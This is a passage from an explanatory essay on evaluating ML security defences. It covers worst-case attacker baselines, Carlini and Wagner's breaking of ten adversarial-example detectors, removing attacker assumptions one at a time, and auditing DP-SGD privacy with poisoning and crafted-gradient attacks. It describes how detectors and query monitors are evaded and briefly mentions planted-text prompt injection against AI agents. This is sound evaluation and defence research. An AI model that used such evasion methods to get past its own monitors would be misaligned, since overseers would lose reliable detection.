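If the attack passes its controls but fails against the detector, the tester has some evidence that R(*T*) is low and that the 31 weaker attackers would fail too. The tester would learn little by removing advantages from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time, so the rest of the budget is better spent on new attacks at the baseline. If the attack fails its controls, the tester should repair it before drawing any conclusion.

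### Why control has to be almost full

If the attacker could set the scores, R(*T*) would be 100% for any detector, so the experiment would give no information about the company's detector. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask for threat models in which no practical attack or defence always succeeds. Carlini and colleagues mention several powers that would make testing an image classifier pointless, such as flipping bits in the stored weights, causing errors in the data pipeline, or altering an image until it actually shows something else.

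To list the powers the attacker should not have, the tester can ask whether each one would defeat even a perfect detector, one that recognises every theft from the true traffic. Deleting the alerts would defeat it, but knowing its weights would not. Influence over training is a matter of degree. Someone who writes all the training data and labels can teach any model that theft is normal, but a good training method might withstand someone who controls a small share. For the company's detector, the list could look like this:

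| Power | In the baseline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights, feature code, threshold and training data | Yes | A good detector could withstand it |
| Scoring unlimited traffic on a private copy | Yes | Follows from having the weights and the code |
| Adding and labelling training connections | Up to 1% of the data | Control of all the data would defeat any training method |
| Installing new weights or feature code | No | Would silence any detector |
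| Raising the threshold or deleting alerts | No | Would silence any detector |
| Sending harmless traffic instead of the database | Doesn't count as success | The attacker hasn't reached the goal |
| Editing the tester's record of successes | No | The record is the result |

This list conflicts with the claim from the previous section, which allowed the intruder one helper, such as an engineer. Some engineers can install new weights, and one who installs a model that gives every connection a score of zero doesn't need to evade the detector. Requiring two people to approve each installation would prevent an engineer from doing this alone. The claim would then depend on the approval rule as well as the detector, and a successful defence at the baseline would not show whether the rule works. The evaluator should write down which safeguard protects each excluded power and have someone test each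 safeguard separately.

Alternatively, the company could treat its check on new weights as part of the defence. The attacker could then submit altered weights, and the experiment would measure how often they passed the check and leaked the database. The experiment would have to bar the attacker from the machine running the check instead, because it can't measure a defence if the attacker controls every part of the system.

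### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout detector. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Following earlier work by Biggio and co-authors, they considered three attackers. The unaware attacker builds adversarial images against the classifier without knowing there is a detector. The fully informed attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. The partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data.

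The table gives the main results for the unaware and fully informed attackers. Distortion is the average distance between the original image and the altered one. It was 2.05 against the unprotected digit classifier.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse: extra class for adversarial images | 98.5% of attacks detected (digits) | 100% success, distortion 2.26 |
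| Gong: separate detection network | 98% detected (digits) | 100% success, distortion 2.31 |
| Metzen: network that reads the classifier's inner layers | 81% detected, 28% false alarms (photographs) | Success with 34% more distortion, still invisible |
| Hendrycks: unusual patterns in the pixels | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Evaded by leaving those patterns unchanged |
| Bhagoji: classifier sees only the main patterns | No separate test | Less robust than an ordinary unprotected network |
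| Li: unusual patterns in the inner layers | 62% detected, 37% false alarms at the first stage (digits) | No further test |
| Grosse: statistical comparison of sets of images | No difference found in sets of 100 digits | No further test |
| Feinman: similarity to training images | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Success on digits, distortion 3.81 |
| Feinman: dropout | 75% of digits and 95% of photographs detected | 98% success, distortion 3.68 on digits |
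| Li: blurring before classification | Corrected 80% of weakly adversarial digits | Success with no extra distortion |

The Hendrycks detector shows how a result against an unaware attacker can mislead. It worked on digits because their borders are almost always blank and the usual attacks put faint marks there. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference in photographs, and an attacker who knew about the borders could leave them unchanged. The two Feinman detectors made attacks on digits noticeably harder, requiring distortions large enough for people to begin to see that something is wrong. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Evading it on photographs required about five times the usual distortion, though the changes remained invisible.

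The first detector in the table comes from a 2017 paper by Grosse, Manoharan and co-authors. The defender trains a classifier, makes adversarial versions of its training images, labels them as an extra class and retrains on all the images. The detector caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images, and the classifier labelled half of the remaining 1.5% correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded. The fully informed attacker ran the same search directly on the retrained classifier and succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than it needed against an unprotected classifier.

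Carlini and Wagner also considered the partly informed attacker worth testing only if the unaware attacker had failed and the fully informed one had succeeded. If the unaware attacker succeeds, a partly informed one can use the same attack, and if the fully informed attacker fails, one who knows less will fail too. The Grosse detector met both conditions, so Carlini and Wagner divided the training images in half, gave one half to the attacker and trained the defender's model on the other. The attacker trained a surrogate with the same defence, attacked it, and tried the resulting images on the defender's model.

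These images succeeded 98% of the time with a distortion of 5.3, more than twice the 2.26 that the fully informed attacker needed. Most of this increase came from hiding the parameters, which forced the attacker to use a surrogate. The same procedure against an unprotected classifier also succeeded 98% of the time and required a distortion of 5.1, so the detector added only about 4%.

The second half of their rule is safe for R but not for M. Dropout still detected 60% of the images from the first informed attack. A tester who took that as a failure and applied the rule would have skipped the partly informed attacker. That attacker succeeded 90% of the time on digits, using images built with the improved method. If the weaker attacker did better than the stronger one, that would indicate a fault in the stronger attack.

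### Starting with the weakest or the strongest attacker

Carlini and Wagner began with the unaware attacker, which takes much less work to test. They could use one existing attack against nearly every detector, whereas the fully informed attacker often needed a new loss function for the particular defence. Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than believed even against an attacker who wasn't trying to evade them, and Carlini and Wagner tested two of these no further.

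If a weak attacker succeeds, every stronger attacker can too, but a weak attacker's failure shows nothing about stronger ones, as the Grosse detector demonstrates. Starting with the weakest attacker is therefore efficient when the tester expects the defence to fail, but a defence that passes still needs the harder tests. Carlini and colleagues later reported that Carlini and Wagner regretted not explaining this. They had included the unaware attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak opponent, and they asked researchers not to cite the paper to justify testing against one.

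Starting with the strongest attacker takes more work at first but makes later failures easier to interpret. Suppose the company's testers begin with an intruder who has only the foothold, and the attack fails. They can't tell whether the intruder needed the weights or the attack software had a fault. If the same software has already succeeded with the weights, a fault is much less likely. The extra work may also be less than it seems. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 study in which rebuilding published defences took five times as long as evaluating them. A tester can reasonably run an off-the-shelf attack for an afternoon, stop if it succeeds, and go to the baseline if it doesn't.

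### The objection that worst-case attackers are unrealistic

Critics of worst-case testing argue that it directs effort towards attacks nobody would carry out. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a common example in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They also repeat a warning from Huang and co-authors that giving the attacker an unrealistic amount of information can make an analysis too pessimistic. A social media site, for instance, might ban someone after the first prohibited upload, so assuming unlimited attempts would overstate what the attacker can do. Gilmer and colleagues want security researchers to study simple attackers first, partly because a defence that can't stop a simple attacker can't stop a sophisticated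 one with the same control over the input.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that tests giving the attacker direct, unlimited access to a model separate it from the system around it, so researchers neglect protections outside the model. All 31 evasion defences in an open-source IBM toolbox either filter the model's inputs or improve its performance on adversarial inputs. They also say that reviewers sometimes reject a new defence because they suspect that an adaptive attack exists, without having one in mind.

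Eykholt and colleagues give the example of an attack by Xu and co-authors on a model that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who knows the model completely and makes extra "covering" requests to disguise the target request. When the attacker had the full access logs, the attack succeeded for 77% of the target requests and 100% of the covering requests. With partial logs, it succeeded for 70% of the target requests and 25% of the covering requests. Eykholt and colleagues doubt that medical staff could get the model or the full logs without help from technical staff, who could bypass the model.

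They also tested a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm when two are too similar. Without the monitor, a gradient attack on a classifier with extra training against such attacks succeeded in all 100 trials, after about 21 queries on average. With it, the attack succeeded in only 7. Inserting 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds raised this to 25, and Eykholt and colleagues report that the attack almost always succeeded with longer gaps. But the extra queries take time or money, and the attacker has to guess how many past queries the monitor checks.

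The usual reply is that the baseline puts a limit on risk but doesn't predict it. If an attacker with all five advantages gets the company's database out in 90% of attempts, the rate for an intruder with only the foothold could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The critics are right to object when someone treats the 90% as a forecast or rejects every defence that fails at the baseline. The query monitor would fail there, because an attacker with a private copy of the model can prepare the input without sending any queries. Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring only slows down attackers who actively probe the model. The monitor may still be worth having against an outsider with no copy, but only an experiment with such an outsider could show how much it helps.

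The reply is weaker when the limit is close to 100%, because the company then learns little about its likely losses. The baseline can still be useful, because a leak can make the fully informed attacker realistic. Eykholt and colleagues describe a leak at the facial recognition company Clearview AI, where a misconfigured server exposed private source code and security credentials that an outsider could have used to download information about the model. A company needs to know in advance how much of its protection such a leak would remove.

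Worst-case tests have uses beyond predicting attacks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it might find it quickly. Some defences, including private training methods, are meant to protect against almost any attacker, and a test against a weak one can't show whether they do.

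A worst-case baseline can include the simple attacks that the critics prefer. The baseline attacker could use any of the crude methods that real criminals use, but M(*T*) includes only what the testers try. A team that spends three months on gradient methods and never tries sending the database out slowly overnight may report a lower success rate than an ordinary thief would achieve. The company's testers should therefore try the crude methods at the baseline, along with the attacks that need the weights.

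## Removing one assumption at a time

Suppose the intruder with every advantage has defeated the company's detector. To find out which advantages the intruder needed, the testers can run a series of experiments on the same defence, removing one assumption at each step. The fall in the success rate at each step shows how much that assumption helped an attacker who had the others.

### Writing assumptions as switches

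The testers first have to state each assumption so precisely that they can add or remove it without changing anything else. "Insider access" is too vague, because it could include reading the weights, altering the labels or both. "The attacker has a copy of the current weights" is precise enough.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) tests AI agents that read emails and files, and varies whether the attacker knows which defence is in place. The attacker can plant text in those files but can't see the user's prompt or the model's weights. In the static setting the attacker doesn't know the defence, while in the adaptive setting the attacker knows it and writes text to evade it. The attacker can't see the defence's configuration, so anyone repeating the experiment would still have to decide what "knows the defence" includes.

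The company's baseline gave the attacker five advantages: the weights, the feature code, the threshold, the training data and some influence over the labels. If the company keeps the weights, code and threshold in one place, a thief would probably take all three, so the testers can treat them as a single switch called "weights", although they then can't measure what each is worth separately. The testers should also add alert feedback, which lets the attacker see which connections the company blocks. An attacker with a private copy of the detector hardly needs this feedback, but it may matter a great deal to one without. The series now has four switches: weights, training data, label influence and alert feedback.

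### What to hold fixed and what to redesign

The goal, the data, the metric and the attack budget should stay the same throughout a series of tests. The company's attacker must always try to get the whole database out unnoticed, and the testers must always use the same database and background traffic.

They also need to know how often the attacker would succeed without trying to evade the detector. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, point out that the attack success rate overstates how well attacks work on poor models. One image classifier in their comparison mislabelled 23.8% of unaltered photographs, so an attack that succeeded 45.4% of the time had added less than it seemed. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose subtracting the square of the original error rate from the square of the attack success rate, which gives 0.454² − 0.238² ≈ 0.15 on a scale from −1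 to 1. The company can simply report how often an undisguised transfer gets through, alongside its other results.

The attack budget is separate from what the attacker knows. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists limits on queries, computing power and time alongside the level of knowledge, and says they all affect the result. If testers spend a month on an attack that uses the weights and an afternoon on one that doesn't, they can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the weights.

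A step can also change two things when the testers mean to change only one. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) vary the attacker's knowledge of the features, algorithm and training examples, and which features the attacker can modify. In one set of experiments on a classifier of handwritten digits, an attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time. When the researchers hid a three-pixel border of each image, which removed 32% of the features, success fell to 3%.

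Hiding the border may not explain the whole fall of 77 points, because the attacker who couldn't see the border also lost access to the real classifier's weights and had to train a surrogate on the cropped images. An experiment with an attacker who sees whole images but has to train a surrogate would separate the two effects.

The attack should change whenever the assumptions about the attacker do. Suppose the company's testers have an attack that scores traffic on a private copy of the detector and succeeds 85% of the time. Without the weights, this attack might succeed only 5% of the time. But an intruder who can still see which connections get blocked would switch to trial and error, and might succeed 75% of the time. Testers who reran the old attack would conclude that access to the weights raised the intruder's success rate by 80 percentage points, when it raised it by only 10.

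Redesigning the attack for each attacker is consistent with changing one thing at a time, because the series compares attackers, and each attacker would choose the best attack available to them. The testers should put the same effort into finding that attack in each experiment.

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked their 576 attacks against an ordinary digit classifier and against one trained to resist attacks. In one comparison, the ten best attacks on the ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445th on the resistant one. They had changed the defence, but changing the attacker's knowledge can also affect which attack works best. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya and colleagues (2023) added surrogate models to an attack that had done badly in an earlier comparison, and it then did well enough to overturn the earlier paper's claims.

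Comparing results from different papers is much less reliable than running a series of tests that removes one assumption at a time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared two attacks that used the same kinds of information against image classifiers of the same design. One succeeded 45.4% of the time and the other 85.8%. The type of information can't explain the gap, which may come from the attacks themselves or from how much each could alter an image, a limit that one of the papers didn't specify.

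### Why attackers don't form a single scale

Many pairs of attackers have no natural order from weaker to stronger. For example, if one attacker has only the weights and another has only alert feedback, either could do better, depending on the detector.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe this mathematically, representing each piece of information as an oracle, a source that the attacker can consult. One oracle dominates another if its output is enough to work out the other's output efficiently. A model's parameters dominate its scores, because someone with the parameters can calculate the scores for any image, and the scores dominate the labels, because they show which label scores highest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) uses similar levels in its tests of language models: complete knowledge, access to scores and access to the final output only.

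The model's architecture doesn't fit on that scale. Someone who knows the architecture can't calculate the scores without the parameters, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat scores and architecture as two sources that an attacker can combine. They draw separate diagrams for information about the model, the data, the training and the defence. An ordering that ranks some pairs but not others is called a partial order.

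The company's four switches define 2⁴ = 16 attackers, which form 120 pairs. In 65 of those pairs, one attacker has every advantage the other has and at least one more, so its best possible attack must do at least as well as the other's. In the remaining 55, each attacker has an advantage the other lacks, so calling either one "stronger" without testing both is a guess.

One advantage can also make another nearly redundant. An intruder who has the detector's weights can work out most of what alert feedback would reveal. Removing only the feedback may therefore change little, even if it would be very useful to an intruder without the weights.

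### Three designs for a series

Starting from the baseline, the testers can remove the assumptions one by one until none remain. They can instead remove each assumption alone, restoring it before they remove the next, or test every combination.

| Design | Experiments with *k* switches | With *k* = 4 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative removal | *k* + 1 | 5 | The worth of each assumption after the earlier ones have gone |
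| Single removal | *k* + 1 | 5 | The worth of each assumption to an attacker who has all the others |
| All combinations | 2*ᵏ* | 16 | The worth of each assumption in every situation |

In a cumulative series, the drops in attack success add up to the difference between the strongest and weakest attackers. This makes the results easy to present, but the drop credited to each assumption can depend on the order of removal. Four assumptions can be removed in 24 orders, and a cumulative series shows only one.

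Removing each assumption on its own gives results that don't depend on the order of removal. They show how much each protection would help if all the others had failed. However, this method never tests an attacker who lacks two or more of the assumed advantages, as the most likely attacker often does.

A company that can't run all 16 experiments can run both of the shorter designs. They share the baseline and the first removal, so together they need 2*k* experiments for *k* assumptions, or 8 for four. If the single removals reduce the attacker's success by much less in total than removing everything does, some assumptions must be making up for the loss of others. The check can miss this, because other combinations of assumptions can have the opposite effect and hide the difference.

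### Substitutes and complements

Suppose the testers have already turned off training data and label influence. The intruder still has the weights and alert feedback, and these are the success rates with and without each:

| | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| With alert feedback | 85% | 75% |
| Without alert feedback | 80% | 5% |

The intruder loses 80 points when both the weights and the feedback are removed, but only 10 when the weights alone are removed and 5 when the feedback alone is removed. Someone who saw only the two smaller results might conclude that neither advantage matters much.

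A cumulative series would give the right total, but the share credited to each advantage would depend on the order of removal. If the testers remove the weights first, the weights seem to be worth 10 points and the feedback 70. If they remove the feedback first, the weights seem to be worth 75 points and the feedback 5. Both results are correct, because the weights are worth 10 points to an intruder who has feedback and 75 to one who doesn't.

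Averaging over both orders gives (10 + 75) / 2 = 42.5 points for the weights and (5 + 70) / 2 = 37.5 for the feedback, which add up to the full 80-point gain. Game theorists use the same method, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint gain among partners. But the averages don't show how much protecting the weights alone would help, which is what the company most needs to know. Suppose the rates for another detector were 85% with both assumptions, 47.5% with weights only, 42.5% with feedback only and 5% with neither. The averages would again be 42.5 and 37.5, but protecting the weights would cut the intruder's success from 85% to 42.5%, compared with only 75% in the original example. The testers should therefore report all four rates and treat the averages as a summary.

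In the original example, the weights and the feedback are close substitutes, because the intruder can use either to find out which traffic the detector accepts. The weights let the intruder test traffic privately on a copy of the detector, while the feedback lets them watch what happens on the live network.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum report a similar pattern in attacks on classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One attack that used only the model's parameters succeeded 97.1% of the time, and one that also used the training data succeeded 97.8% of the time. Three attacks without the parameters used the training data, the training method and a guess at the architecture, and succeeded between 72.4% and 93.5% of the time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that data and training information are crucial to an attacker without the parameters but add little for one who has them.

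The evidence that similar data is "crucial" is weaker. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rely mainly on an attack that lacked such data and succeeded only 47.2% of the time, against 87.0% and 92.6% for two attacks that had it. But the attack without the data also used a different method against a custom-built model, and they call its results unreliable. A series of tests that kept the same attack team and model, and varied only access to the data, could settle how much the data helped.

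Surrogates may also be a poorer substitute for the parameters when the model has a strong defence. In the same survey, an attack using surrogates succeeded between 41.4% and 52.2% of the time against four defended models. Against a fifth, which was trained to resist such attacks, it succeeded 21.6% of the time. That model already mislabelled 12.9% of unaltered images, so the attack added less than 9 points. Two assumptions that are substitutes against one defence may therefore not be substitutes against another.

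Complements are assumptions that help the attacker much more together than separately. The detector's weights and its feature code could be complements if the company kept them in different places, because an intruder would need the code to turn traffic into the right row of numbers and the weights to score that row. Suppose the success rate is 80% with both and 5% otherwise. Removing either one lowers the success rate by 75 points, and so does removing both. Adding the drops from the two single removals would give 150 points, twice the actual effect of removing both.

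The company can protect either one of two complements, but it has to protect both substitutes. If the testers had looked only at single removals, they would have dismissed two substitutes that both needed protection, or protected two complements when one was enough.

### Choosing the order

In a cumulative series, the testers should first remove the advantage that the deployment most reliably denies the attacker. Each experiment then represents the strongest attacker who remains if the company relies only on its most dependable protections. A reader who trusts only the first two protections can use the result of the third experiment.

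The company might be most confident that an intruder can't influence the labels, if two people check each one, and next most confident that the intruder can't access the training data, if it keeps the data on a separate server. It should be less confident about the weights, since one stolen copy would be enough. It can't reliably keep alert feedback from the intruder, because blocked connections fail visibly. The evaluation would then remove label influence first, followed by access to the training data, access to the weights and alert feedback.

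An attacker's knowledge of the defence's design is usually one of the last advantages to remove. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the detector, because developers often publish the code and attackers can otherwise infer it or break into a network to get it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) accepts that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic, but warns that an evaluation in which attackers don't know the features or the learning algorithm relies on secrets that defenders may not be able to keep. Testing against such attackers is still useful if the report states which secret the result depends on.

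The order of removal determines which combinations the company sees, so the testers should add experiments where they suspect substitution. Two assumptions are likely to be substitutes if both help the attacker answer the same question, such as "Will this connection raise an alert?" In the company's order, the testers remove the weights while the intruder still has feedback, and measure a fall of only 10 points. One more experiment, with the weights but no feedback, would show that the weights become very valuable once the feedback is gone.

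Testers can skip some experiments. If an attacker with both the weights and the training data convincingly fails, an attacker with only one of them should also fail. This relies on the testers having found a good attack, so they should still test at least some of the weaker attackers. If a weaker attacker does clearly better than a stronger one, the stronger attack needs more work.

### Ablation studies and factorial experiments

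A series of this kind resembles an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. Carlini and colleagues recommend ablation studies that remove combinations of a defence's components, and ask anyone who combines several defences to explain why the combination is useful. Removing parts of a defence should make attacks succeed more often, whereas removing an attacker's advantages should make them succeed less often. In either case, removing one item at a time can miss items that substitute for each other. For example, two filters that catch the same attacks will each seem unnecessary when removed alone.

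The textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* describes the standard statistical method for this problem, which is to test all 2*ᵏ* combinations of *k* factors that each have two settings. The main effect of a factor is the average result with the factor on minus the average with it off. For the company's weights, this is (85 + 80) / 2 − (75 + 5) / 2 = 42.5 points, the same as the average over both orders. With more than two factors, the main effect and the average over all orders can differ.

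The interaction between two factors measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. It is half the difference between the effect of the weights with feedback and their effect without it:

½ × (10 − 75) = −32.5 points.

If each switch is coded so that "on" helps the attacker, a negative interaction means the advantages are substitutes and a positive one means they are complements. If the interaction is zero, the weights help the attacker equally with or without feedback.

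The chapter includes a real experiment with a similar pattern. Bucciarelli and co-authors studied how to extract a useful protein from silk by washing the filament in baths. They tested two settings each for the number of baths, time, temperature and salt concentration, and ran each of the 16 combinations three times. Averaging their results over the other two factors gives the share of the silk's mass that washed away:

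| | 70 °C | 98 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Low salt concentration | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| High salt concentration | 21.4% | 26.4% |

Raising the salt concentration added about 17 points at the lower temperature but fewer than 6 at the higher one. Heat and salt were partly substitutes, perhaps because only a limited amount of material could wash away. Attack success rates are also limited, because they cannot exceed 100%, so two advantages that each bring the attacker close to 100% will look like substitutes even if they work in different ways.

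Testing all the combinations makes good use of the experiments, because each one contributes to the estimate for every factor. With four switches, the 16 experiments contain eight pairs for each switch that differ only in that switch, while a cumulative series contains only one. ReliaWiki's *General Full Factorial Designs* explains that changing one factor at a time while keeping the rest constant does not reveal interactions.

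When resources are limited, the textbook recommends giving priority to main effects and interactions between a few factors, which are more likely to matter than interactions between many. This is a sensible way to choose which of the 16 experiments to run, but it can fail in security tests. Suppose the weights, the training data and alert feedback are each enough for the intruder to succeed. Removing one or two of them would change almost nothing. Only an experiment that removed all three would show that they mattered, so the testers should always include the attacker with none of the advantages.

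Attackers also differ from silk because people design each attack and learn as they work. Bucciarelli and co-authors randomised the order of their runs so that changes in humidity and room temperature wouldn't favour particular settings. The company's testers could do the same, but an idea they have in the last experiment might have improved the first. They should go back and try it in the first experiment too, because otherwise part of the difference between the two attackers may reflect the testers' experience.

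### What the company can decide from a series

The series of tests shows that a leak of the weights would raise the intruder's success rate from 5% to 80%, even if the company still hid all the alert feedback. The company couldn't have learned this from a single test. Testing only the intruder with neither weights nor feedback would have given the 5% figure, and testing only the intruder with both would have given 85%.

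The difference between substitutes and complements affects how much the company can rely on its protections. Suppose that each of two protections has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other. With the weights and feedback as substitutes, the intruder's expected success rate is

0.81 × 5% + 0.09 × 80% + 0.09 × 75% + 0.01 × 85% ≈ 19%.

If the weights and feature code are complements, the intruder benefits only when both protections fail. The expected rate is then 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 80% ≈ 6%. In both cases, a test with the protections working would give 5%.

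Real protections may not fail independently. One stolen administrator password could expose both the weights and the code, so storing them separately would add little security. The company would need to check who can access both before counting one protection as a backup for the other.

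## A complete series with numbers: auditing private training

The company's detector and its success rates are imaginary. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) ran a real series of experiments on a training method that protects private data. They tested six attackers, from a customer who can only query the finished model to someone who controls almost everything about its training. The method has a mathematically proven limit on what even the strongest attacker can learn, so they could compare the results of their strongest attack with that limit.

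### Differential privacy and epsilon

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease and lets outsiders use it. Anyone who can work out that Anna's record was in the training data learns that she has the disease. Outsiders can often work this out because models tend to fit the records they trained on better than other records.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Let *D* be a dataset, *D′* the same dataset with one record added, and *M*(*D*) everything the attacker sees after training on *D*. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to different outcomes. The training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of outcomes,

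Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure, which Nasr, Song and colleagues set at 0.00001.

Suppose that when Anna's record isn't in the data, an attacker wrongly concludes that it is 1% of the time. When her record is in the data, the attacker can correctly identify this at most about 2.7% of the time if ε is 1, 7.4% if ε is 2 and 55% if ε is 4. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 3,000 and the guarantee no longer restricts this attacker.

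### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient for each one and moves the weights in the average direction that reduces the loss. DP-SGD adds two operations. It first clips each example's gradient *v* to a maximum length *C*, replacing it with

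*v* · min(1, *C* / |*v*|).

If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.6 stays as it is. DP-SGD then adds Gaussian noise, scaled to *C*, to every number in the combined gradient. Clipping stops Anna's record from moving the sum by more than *C*, and the noise makes a move of that size hard to detect.

Each training step leaks a little information about the training data, and the guarantee has to cover all the steps together. Adding up the ε of every step gives a total above 10,000 for an accurate network, but researchers have found better ways to combine the steps and can prove values below 10 for the same algorithm.

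The noise also makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for the CIFAR-10 photographs in which the best accuracy was 60% with ε near 1, and exceeding 80% required ε near 8. Engineers therefore have a reason to accept a weak guarantee and hope that the real leakage is much smaller. An audit can test whether it is by attacking the training method and measuring how much it leaks.

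### A limit for the strongest attacker

The proof for DP-SGD also assumes an attacker with almost full control, who sees the model after every step, chooses the dataset and can replace one record's gradient with any vector. The attacker doesn't know which examples went into each batch or the random noise, which they could subtract if they knew it.

Some of these assumptions exist because they make the mathematics easier. For example, most organisations release only the final model, but Nasr, Song and colleagues knew of no general way to calculate how much a deep network's final model leaks on its own.

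Auditors of DP-SGD start with a proven upper limit on leakage, which testers of an ordinary detector don't have. If the strongest attack comes close to this limit, the attack is nearly as good as possible and the proven limit could not be much lower. If the measured leakage exceeds the limit by more than sampling error, the code or the proof is wrong. A result far below the limit is as ambiguous as any other failed attack.

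### The guessing game

Nasr, Song and colleagues turn the definition into a game. An algorithm called the crafter produces *D* and *D′*. The trainer secretly picks one at random and trains on it. A second algorithm, the distinguisher, examines whatever the trainer reveals and guesses which dataset the trainer used. A false positive is a guess of *D′* when the trainer used *D*, and a false negative is the reverse.

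After many rounds, the testers can convert the two error rates, FP and FN, into a lower bound on ε. Let *S* be the outcomes that lead the distinguisher to guess *D′*. Their probability is 1 − FN when the trainer uses *D′* and FP when the trainer uses *D*. The definition therefore requires 1 − FN ≤ e^ε · FP + δ, or

FN + e^ε · FP ≥ 1 − δ.

The same argument for guesses of *D* gives

FP + e^ε · FN ≥ 1 − δ.

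Solving each inequality for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FN) / FP) and ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FP) / FN),

and the testers report the larger value. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which sets out the same derivation, replaces the measured rates with cautious confidence limits, because a finite number of trials gives only an estimate. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates the highest and lowest rates reasonably consistent with a count of successes.

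The statistical correction can matter more than the attack. In one experiment, Nasr, Song and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with a guarantee of ε = 4, and their weakest attacker had a true positive rate of 0.017 and a false positive rate of 0.002. Without the correction, these rates give a bound of ln(0.01699 / 0.002) ≈ 2.14. But with 1,000 trials of each kind, a rate of 0.002 is only two false positives, and the 95% limits allow a true positive rate as low as 0.0099 and a false positive rate as high as 0.0072. These limits reduce the bound to about 0.32, close to the published figure of 0.31. More trials might have raised the bound considerably with the same attack.

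The number of trials also limits the highest bound that an audit can report. If the distinguisher makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials of each kind, its true error rates could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00368. The bound is then

ln((1 − 0.00001 − 0.00368) / 0.00368) ≈ 5.60.

An audit of this size can't confirm a leak of ε = 10 even if the attacker always guesses correctly. A million trials of each kind could confirm a leak of up to about ε = 12.5, but the 1,000-trial experiments took 3,000 hours of processor time for the weakest attacker alone.

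### Six attackers

Nasr, Song and colleagues used the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and Purchase (customers' shopping records). The table lists the attackers from weakest to strongest, with some of the reported bounds.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker inserts | Lower bound on ε, and guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Outputs of the final model | A random record | 0.31 of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
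| Static poisoning | Final model | One crafted record | Higher than API access on all three datasets |
| Intermediate models | The model after every step | One crafted record | 0.25 of 2 (Purchase) |
| Adaptive poisoning | The model after every step | A new crafted record at each step | 0.37 of 2 (Purchase) |
| Gradient attack | The model after every step | A crafted gradient | 0.3 of 1 |
| Malicious dataset | The model after every step | A crafted gradient, in a crafted dataset | 3.6 of 4 |

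The API attacker computes the model's loss on the extra record and guesses *D′* if the loss is low. On MNIST this attack did little better than chance, perhaps because the digits are so alike that one more makes little difference. The static attacker trains surrogate models and alters an example until the surrogates get it badly wrong. A model that fits this example has probably trained on it.

The adaptive attacker uses the current weights to design each new record so that one training step on it changes the model's loss on a separate test input. The gradient attacker inserts a gradient directly instead of a record. This gradient pushes half of a group of rarely changing weights up and the other half down. Its length is exactly *C*, so clipping doesn't shrink it. The distinguisher then looks for this watermark among the noise.

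With an ordinary dataset, the gradients of other examples partly obscure the watermark. The strongest attacker therefore labels random inputs with whatever the untrained model already predicts, so they produce almost no gradient. Noise would soon change those predictions, so the attacker also sets the learning rate to zero. The attacker may do both because the guarantee has to hold for every dataset and learning rate. Since the weights no longer move, the attacker presumably reads the watermark from the noisy updates.

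### Reading the series from the strongest attacker down

Nasr, Song and colleagues started with the weakest attacker and added advantages. In reverse, their series starts from a worst-case baseline, which reached an ε of 3.6 out of a possible 4. Because ε is an exponent, these values correspond to ratios of about 37 and 55. The baseline is a good positive control for the gradient attack, which uses the same distinguisher, but a much weaker one for the other four attacks, which rely on the loss instead of the watermark.

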